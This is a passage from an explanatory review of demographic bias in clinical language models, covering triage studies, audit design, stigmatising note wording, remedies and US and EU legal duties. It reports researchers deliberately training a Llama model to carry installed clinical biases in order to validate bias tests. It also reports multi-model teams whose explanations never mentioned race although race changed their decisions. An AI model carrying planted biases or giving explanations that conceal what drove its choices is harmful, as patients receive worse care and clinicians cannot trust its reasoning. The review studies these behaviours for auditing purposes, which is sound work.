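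After retraining, the typical score for explanations about female patients fell from 3.02 to 0.13, a much larger change than for male patients. The simpler explanation is that the model used fewer feminine words. If retraining had instead removed a separate stereotype from each field, the scores should have moved towards zero from both above and below.

The researchers retrained another copy of the model to choose answers, and its accuracy gaps changed too. The gap between men and women narrowed from 1.6 to 1.0 percentage points, but accuracy for both fell below accuracy for patients whose gender was not stated. The gap between the best and worst ethnic groups grew from 6.0 to 7.9 points, and Black patients went from the group with the highest accuracy to the group with the lowest. With 96 original test cases, a single case can change a group's accuracy by about a point, so some of these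 changes may be due to chance.

Benkirane and colleagues also removed the four answer options while keeping the cases the same. The wording scores of two GPT-4 models stayed close to zero, but those of two Claude models fell from near zero to between −2.5 and −5.7, and were lowest for female patients. This seems to support the view that the kind of question matters. But the score adds up a value for every word, so longer explanations could also push it further from zero. The study also does not break down this result by field.

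### Models trained on medical text

If medicine's written record causes the bias, models trained on more medical text should show more of it. Purkayastha and colleagues tested six models, including two that were medically trained. Of the six, OpenBioLLM was the least stable, changing more than 60% of its answers for several demographic descriptions, while MedGemma changed its answers least often on average. In the study of children's triage, however, MedGemma changed its answer in 72% of cases. Medical training alone evidently does not predict how a model will behave, and neither study compared specialties. Tsintsiper and colleagues call for comparing medical and general models to find out whether specialised training reduces or reinforces these patterns.

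Finished models differ in size, design and later training as well as in training text, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the text. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* came closer by training nine small models from scratch. The researchers trained each of three model designs on each of three text collections, one of healthcare text (HC4) and two of general text, using the same amount of text each time. They then gave the models cases of patients in pain. For each demographic group, they counted the drugs that a model was significantly more likely to prescribe than for a patient of unstated background, and subtracted those it was less likely to prescribe.

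Models trained on HC4, a collection of medical writing, tended to overprescribe pain medication for Black patients, while those trained on general text tended to underprescribe it, especially drugs other than opioids. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the written-record view. US doctors have a long history of undertreating Black patients' pain, so that view would predict that models trained on medical writing would underprescribe.

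A defender could reply that HC4 contains little writing that would record doctors' habits. It consists almost entirely of research papers and abstracts. Clinical guidelines make up about 0.03% of it, and its listed sources include no hospital notes. Papers about undertreatment might even teach a model to link Black patients with opioids.

The design of the model mattered as well. One Llama model trained on web text overprescribed opioids for every ethnic group except Asian patients, while other models trained on general text mostly underprescribed them. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of text and design. Because training starts from random values, two models with the same text and design can still differ, so without repeat runs nobody can tell how much of the pattern comes from the text. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 179 million parameters.

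Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, compared the predictions of ClinicalBERT, an older model that fills in missing words, with hospital notes the model had learned from. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, varied the patient's race and sex, and measured the probability the model gave to words such as "refused" and "agreed". Of 32 significant differences from White men, 21 went in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men.

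Soetan's evidence is too weak to support the conclusion that the model mostly generated these biases itself instead of inheriting them. If the model's associations had no relation to the notes, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur about 11% of the time. ClinicalBERT had also learned from general text before it saw any hospital notes, and Soetan did not count words in that text. The word counts used each patient's race from the hospital's records, but if a note did not mention race, the model had no direct way to link its words to a racial group.

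### Original text or later training

A model could acquire a bias from the text it first learns from or from later training. Evidence from the text leaves a lot unexplained. Hansen and colleagues found that web text mentioned women near rheumatoid arthritis less often than their share of patients would suggest, yet GPT-4 portrayed nearly all patients with the disease as women. They also found a race word within 50 words of only about 8% of disease mentions, so a model has far fewer examples to learn from about race than about gender.

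GPT-4 made most of the patients it wrote with high blood pressure men, while Ahsan and colleagues list the condition among those for which OLMo wrote too many women. The two models are unlikely to have learned opposite tendencies from the same written record, so their developers must have used different text or different later training.

Instruction tuning can turn a slight preference into a nearly fixed answer. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) measured how evenly models spread their probability over five possible answers when predicting the judgements of different demographic groups. On a scale from 0 (all on one answer) to 1 (an even spread), models averaged 0.919 before tuning and 0.274 after it. With only two possible answers, those values would correspond to splits of about 67% to 33% and 95% to 5%. A model that had correctly learned that two thirds of patients with depression are women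 might therefore, after tuning, assign a probability of about 95% to any such patient being a woman. The study's questions were not medical, so this example only illustrates what tuning could do.

Tuning may have less effect on which group ranks first. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that tuning raised the levels of expertise models attributed to people in different jobs but left the order of demographic groups largely unchanged. Together, these results suggest that the original training text sets the direction of a bias and later training exaggerates it. But later training can also shift the balance between groups, as it did for Llama 2 70B in Chen and colleagues' tests.

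Nobody appears to have separated the two stages specialty by specialty. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) offers a suitable design from survey research, with three versions of the same test:

- the original model with a plain text prompt
- the tuned model with the same plain prompt
- the tuned model with its usual chat format

Comparing the original and tuned models on the plain prompt shows the effect of tuning, and comparing the tuned model's results in its two formats shows the effect of the format. If the original Llama made 60% of heart patients men and the tuned one made 90% of them men from the same prompt, tuning would be responsible for the extra 30 points.

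Researchers have also deliberately trained Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients (*How to train your model organism*, 2026). Later training can therefore create a bias about one disease or one treatment decision. Models with known biases are useful for checking whether a test can detect them, but they do not show that commercial models acquired their biases in this way.

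### One experiment for all five explanations

A single crossed experiment, which tests every combination of the factors that matter, could compare the explanations directly. It might look like this:

1. Doctors write 600 cases in each of four fields: cardiology, psychiatry, dermatology and gastroenterology. Some conditions are equally common in men and women, and others are not.
2. A panel of doctors answers every case without knowing the patient's sex or race. Half of the cases in each field are clear, meaning that nearly all the doctors agree, and half are unclear.
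3. Each case has five versions: a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman, a White man, and a patient described only by an irrelevant detail such as the day of the appointment.
4. The model answers the same five questions in every field: the likeliest diagnosis, its probability, how urgent the case is, whether to order another test, and whether to refer the patient to a mental health service.
5. The researchers run everything ten times, on both the original and tuned versions of an open model whose training text is public.

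This would produce 600,000 answers per model, about a third as many as the enlarged emergency study collected. Cases would be equally difficult across fields, unlike in the existing comparisons. An interaction test would then show whether the demographic gaps differ between fields.

| Explanation | Result it would need |
|---|---|
| Written record | Cardiology and psychiatry have different gaps even for conditions equally common in both sexes, and the gaps match word counts in each field's part of the training text |
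| Disease frequency | Gaps appear only for conditions that are more common in one group, and the stated probabilities are close to the real figures |
| Kind of question | Referral decisions have large gaps and urgency decisions small ones in all four fields, with little difference between fields |
| Missing data | The model is less accurate for one group, its errors do not favour any particular diagnosis, and adding examples of that group reduces them |
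| Noise and study design | Gaps between groups are no larger than those between repeated runs, and the order of the fields changes with a new set of cases |

The researchers should include a model with a bias deliberately installed in one field. If the experiment failed to detect that bias, finding no difference between fields in the other models would be weak evidence that none exists. Part of the dermatology set would also need photographs, because a written description removes the step where a shortage of images of dark skin would matter most.

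More than one explanation could be right. For example, referral decisions might have the largest gaps in every field, as the question view predicts, and the favoured group might also differ between cardiology and psychiatry, as the written-record view predicts. Because the experiment varies the field, the question and the clarity of the case separately, it could then be used to estimate how much each contributes.

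## Testing and using a model in a particular department

A single fairness figure for a whole hospital can hide a serious problem in one clinic. If a model recommends a test equally often for men and women in 19 of 20 equally busy clinics, but 20 percentage points less often for women in the other one, the hospital-wide gap is only 1 point.

Opposite biases in different patient groups can also cancel out in an average. In the Boston triage study by Young and Matthews, GPT-4.1-Nano looked close to fair overall, rating the woman as less urgent 1.11 times for every time it rated the man as less urgent. The ratio was 0.80 among patients aged 18 to 44, a slight bias against men, but 1.68 among those aged 65 and over. A geriatric clinic that relied on the average would miss the bias against its female patients.

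Passing a bias test in one clinic also does not show that a model will pass in another. In one set of emergency cases, models referred patients labelled as homeless for mental health care too often, but when the complaint was dizziness, they referred them less often than patients with no demographic label. A department therefore has to test a model on the complaints its own patients have.

Few hospitals seem to audit models department by department, and published examples are hard to find. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage, but the findings on equity were projections based on assumptions, not observed results. Health organisations have asked the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for help evaluating AI tools, according to Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from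 sweeping AI request for information*. The audit below therefore borrows more from research methods than from established hospital practice.

### An audit in seven steps

1. List the decisions the model will affect, such as which tests to order or whom to refer, and test each one separately.
2. Choose the patient groups, and write down in advance which differences between them the clinical facts would justify.
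3. Build cases from the department's own notes, with versions that differ only in how they describe the patient.
4. Run the versions repeatedly, using the same model, settings and instructions that clinicians will use.
5. Count the changes in each direction and test whether they are more lopsided than chance would produce.
6. Ask clinicians to review the cases that changed, along with a sample of those that did not.
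7. Repeat the audit whenever the supplier may have changed the model.

Writing down which differences are justified before seeing the results stops staff from excusing each gap afterwards. Bellibatlu and colleagues keep a register of which direction of difference a clinician could defend for each patient attribute and decision. A cardiology department might accept that a model suggests a tear in a heart artery sooner for a young woman, because that condition is more common in women, but it should not accept the model suggesting fewer blood tests for her.

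Switching off randomness changes what the audit measures. If a label raises the chance of a referral from 49% to 51%, a model that always picks the more likely answer will switch from "no" to "yes" every time. In ordinary use, with randomness on, the same label would add only 2 referrals per 100 cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend mixing the versions in random order, so that a change in the online service during the test does not affect one group more than another.

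Clinicians need to see the two demographic versions of a case side by side. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) tested teams of models in which several models assess a patient and another combines their answers. In one part of the study, the triage decision differed between demographic versions in 62 of 720 paired runs, yet none of the 1,983 written explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Some of the 62 differences may have been random, but a reviewer reading the explanations one patient at a time would have had no reason to suspect that race had affected the decisions.

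The unchanged cases also need checking, because a model that undertreats everyone equally will pass any comparison between groups. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, would be unsafe for triage even without any sex bias, because it put only 1.6% of the Boston patients in the most urgent level, while hospital staff had put 16.8% there.

The last step is necessary because suppliers can update an online model without changing its name. A newer version may not be better, as GPT-5's results on the emergency cases showed.

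### How many cases to test

Only the pairs in which the two versions get different answers can show which group the model favours. The number of cases therefore depends on how often the answers disagree:

cases needed = disagreeing pairs wanted / share of pairs that disagree

If 10% of pairs disagree and the department wants 25 disagreeing pairs, it needs 25 / 0.10, or 250 cases.

Bellibatlu and colleagues use 25 disagreeing pairs as an illustration and warn that this number does not guarantee a reliable test. With 25 pairs, the split has to be at least 18 to 7 to be statistically significant. If a model rated women as less urgent twice as often as men, an audit of that size would detect the bias only about 37% of the time. Detecting it about 80% of the time would take roughly 70 disagreeing pairs. For a nine-to-one bias, like DeepSeek's for chest pain, 25 pairs would almost always be enough.

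The table uses 10% and two of the rates at which Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model disagreed with itself.

| Decision | Pairs that disagree | Cases for 25 disagreeing pairs | Cases for 70 disagreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise caution with a controlled drug | 17.9% | about 140 | about 390 |
| Worked example | 10% | 250 | 700 |
| Move the patient to intensive care | 2.2% | about 1,100 | about 3,200 |

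A department can estimate its own rate of disagreeing pairs in a pilot, but a very small pilot will give a misleading estimate. When Bellibatlu and colleagues went from four vignettes to sixteen, their estimate of the cases needed to get 25 disagreeing pairs rose from 184 to 289. Omar and colleagues were more cautious in their first emergency study, using 500 cases per group after calculating that they needed 252.

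Many clinics will not have 1,100 suitable notes, and rerunning the few they have is not a substitute for finding more. They could pool cases with the same kind of clinic at other hospitals. They could also ask the model for a probability instead of a yes or no, because small changes in a probability are easier to detect than rare changes in a decision.

### Where four departments should start

| Department | Test first | Compare | Warning sign |
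|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | Missed heart disease in women | Male and female versions of notes from patients with confirmed heart disease | The correct diagnosis ranks lower for the woman, or the model recommends fewer follow-up tests |
| Psychiatry | Treatment by race | Black, White and unlabelled versions of cases with a settled diagnosis | The model omits standard medication or suggests a restrictive measure for one group |
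| Dermatology | Photographs by skin tone | Photographs of different patients with the same confirmed diseases | Accuracy is lower on dark skin |
| Emergency medicine | Urgency together with mental health referral | Versions that differ in sex, race or housing, separately for each complaint | Changes run mostly in one direction |

In cardiology, the audit should concentrate on decisions that depend on the diagnosis and report results by age. In the triage study, DeepSeek's bias against women was strongest at ages 45 to 64 (2.90 to 1), and Gemini's was strongest at 65 and over (2.13 to 1). Young and Matthews contrast this with research on hospital patients with heart attacks, where the gap in death rates between women and men was widest at younger ages. A department that tested only younger women because of that gap could miss the ages at which the model is most biased.

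Psychiatry needs a different statistical approach because its most worrying errors may be rare. If a model suggests guardianship in 1% of answers about Black patients with ordinary depression, the chance of seeing at least one such suggestion is 63% in 100 answers and 95% in 300. A clinician should read every answer instead of waiting for a statistically significant difference. The department should also check whether the model overdiagnoses schizophrenia in Black patients.

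A dermatology department cannot change a patient's skin tone as easily as a word in a note, so it has to compare different patients, which takes more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% on light skin to 65% on dark skin, it would need about 140 photographs of each skin tone. The two sets should contain the same diseases in similar proportions, and the same kind of photograph that the clinic will use. A clinic whose patients send phone pictures learns little from a test on magnified images or written cases.

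An emergency department testing a model should keep all five urgency levels and look at urgency and mental health referrals together. If changing only a patient's demographic label lowers the urgency and adds a mental health referral, the model may be treating a physical complaint as a psychological one, and clinicians should read those cases first. The department should report results separately for back pain, chest pain and dizziness.

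### Why the wording of real notes matters

Invented vignettes are usually neutral, but real notes contain the opinions of the people who wrote them. A doctor may write that a patient "still has 10/10 pain" or that he "is insisting" on it. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether such wording changes the advice of nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It covered four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a disorder with widespread pain and no confirming laboratory test.

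The researchers wrote one neutral case for each condition and then replaced up to 21 passages with language that doubted, blamed or insulted the patient. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. The model chose one of four care plans. The least intensive plan scored 0, the two intermediate plans each scored 50, and the most intensive scored 100.

Stigmatising language moved all nine models towards less intensive care. One sentence was enough to change the decisions significantly, and more sentences had a larger effect. Expressions of doubt lowered treatment scores the most, and fibromyalgia was the worst-affected condition, perhaps because the models had no test result to counter the doubt. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's name, age, sex or race.

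The experiment was limited by its use of only four basic cases, since changing the demographic details to make 128 versions of each added no new clinical situations. The most complete plan is also not always the best one. Some of the rewording may have changed the facts. In one neutral passage, the patient has eight to ten pain crises a year, while in its counterpart he is described as "narcotic dependent" and a frequent visitor. A doctor might reasonably interpret those descriptions differently.

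In October 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues published *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* in *npj Digital Medicine*, a study that checked models' choices against what happened to real patients (summarised in UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026). They used records from emergency departments at Stanford and in Boston to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open models had to choose whom to treat first. When the models had only neutral clinical information, well over half of their choices were the patient who later deteriorated.

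The researchers then added one detail to that patient's record. In *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, Alexander (2026) reports that describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model's choice away from the patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and that mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising phrases had this effect more often than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

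Here too, the two phrases in a pair did not always mean the same thing. One pair was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Patients described in these two ways face different medical risks, so some of the wording effect comes from clinical differences. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the patient the models moved down was the one who got worse.

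Neither result means that race is irrelevant. In Soetan's counts, "refused" was more common in Black patients' hospital notes. A model could ignore the word "Black" and still lead to worse care for Black patients if their notes contain more such language. Swapping the race label would not reveal the problem, because both versions of the note would contain the same hostile sentence.

An audit should therefore include a second comparison, in which a clinician rewrites a sample of notes in neutral language without changing the facts and the model answers both versions. The department can then check which groups' notes needed the most rewriting. Software could help find notes that contain stigmatising language. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* reports that a small Llama model, trained for the purpose, identified them with 97.2% accuracy, and with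 97.9% accuracy at another hospital system. Even so, if 5% of notes contained stigmatising language and the model were right 97.2% of the time both on those notes and on the rest, about a third of the notes it flagged would contain none.

### Instructions to be fair

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant personal details. In the enlarged emergency study, this kind of prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o cases, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, but a reduced bias can still be large. Bhansali and colleagues found that the effect of such a prompt on epilepsy advice differed between models and that some disparities remained.

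Young and Matthews also tested a fairness instruction in their triage study. The agreement score in the table measures how closely the model matched hospital staff. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Model | Flip rate, usual prompt | Flip rate, fairness instruction | Women rated less urgent for each man, usual prompt | Same ratio, fairness instruction | Agreement, usual prompt | Agreement, name, age and sex removed |
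|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 2.15 | 2.12 | 0.535 | 0.446 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.496 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.458 | 0.417 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.436 | 0.208 |

The instruction improved Gemini's results without reducing agreement, but barely improved DeepSeek's, where improvement was most needed. It made GPT-4.1-Nano far less stable and reversed the direction of its bias, so that men more often got the less urgent rating.

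Asking a model to reason step by step had equally uneven results. It lowered all five triage models' agreement with hospital staff, and Gemini put 93% of patients in the most urgent level, which would make triage pointless. In radiology, Horiuchi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning might reduce demographic differences without lowering accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' study, extra reasoning weakened but did not remove the effect of stigmatising language, and it worked better than having the model rewrite the note neutrally before deciding. Remedies, like models, need testing in the department that will use them.

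### Permission to abstain

A model should be able to answer that it does not have enough information. When Tsintsiper and colleagues allowed this, ChatGPT stopped guessing the sex of undescribed patients altogether. This result is a good reason to avoid forcing a choice where nobody needs an answer.

The evidence does not cover treatment, and the same model's lists of diagnoses still often differed between male and female versions of a case. Patients in an emergency department also need someone to make a decision when the model abstains. If the model passes its uncertain cases to a clinician, the department should compare how often this happens for each group and how long those patients then wait. A model that abstained mainly on homeless patients, for example, could delay their care even if none of its recommendations were biased.

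### Removing demographic details

Hiding the patient's name, age and sex nearly eliminated Gemini's flips and removed DeepSeek's lean against women, but it also cut Nemotron's agreement with hospital staff by more than half. Hiding age may account for part of DeepSeek's improvement, because a ratio of 1.25 remained in a follow-up that hid only the name and sex.

Hiding patients' demographic details from a model to reduce bias removes information that doctors often need. Valproate, for example, is an established drug for bipolar disorder, but it can cause serious birth defects, so doctors avoid it where they can in women who might become pregnant. A model that isn't given the patient's sex or age could recommend it to a 25-year-old woman without any warning. Hiding that a patient is homeless could be just as harmful if the model then recommends discharging someone who has no refrigerator for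 insulin.

Removal can also fail because other details give the same information. Young and Matthews cite *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) as evidence that indirect clues in a note can trigger bias after explicit labels are removed. *Disparity Laundering* tested teams of models and found that removing every race word before the final step changed the triage gap by at most about 0.02. The earlier models had already turned the bias into urgency levels and test orders, which looked like ordinary clinical data. A hospital that wants to hide a detail therefore has to hide it from every model, starting with the first.

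Removing demographic details is safer as a check. For example, the department can run a case through the model with and without the patient's race, and send the case to a clinician if the advice changes.

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes a model's answers steadier but does not remedy bias. Five-run voting removed 39% of the random disagreement in Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model. But if a model refers men 45% of the time and women 55% of the time, a vote over five runs refers about 41% of men and 59% of women, widening the gap from 10 points to almost 19.

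### Legal duties in December 2026

Section 92.210 of the US federal health rules bans hospitals that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support patient care (AGORA, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). Since 1 May 2025, these hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use those attributes as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one (text republished by CustomsMobile, 2024).

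The rule's definition of a tool covers any technology that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions but excludes software for tasks such as scheduling, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. Whole patient notes normally include the patient's age and sex, so a language model given those notes probably falls under the rule. HHS does not state how often a hospital must reassess a tool.

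In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the parts listed in HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), which confirms that the other provisions remain in force. HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, national origin, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex.

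Enforcement is less certain than the written requirements. The American College of Radiology attributed this to changing policy priorities, a reorganisation of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the removal of online guidance. HHS also issued a 2026 rule under which unequal results without proof of intent, known as disparate impact, can no longer establish discrimination under Title VI, a separate civil rights law covering race and national origin. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines what the change could mean for health care. Bias in a model is rarely intentional, so the change may make some complaints harder to pursue.

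The law is also a poor guide to which groups to test. It does not list income or housing, although homelessness produced some of the largest differences in the emergency studies.

Separate US rules on transparency apply to developers of certified health record software. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a guide from the federal office that certifies the software, says clinicians can have access to information on how certain decision tools were developed and tested, but each organisation decides who sees it. ONC's definition covers models that learn from training data and produce predictions or recommendations, but developers decide whether a product meets it. A general chatbot that a doctor opens in a web browser would not come with this information. In August 2026, the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, showed recent changes to these rules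 and more on the way, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on them.

That month, the US Food and Drug Administration was still seeking views on how to regulate generative AI in patient care (Reuter, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, 2026). The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).
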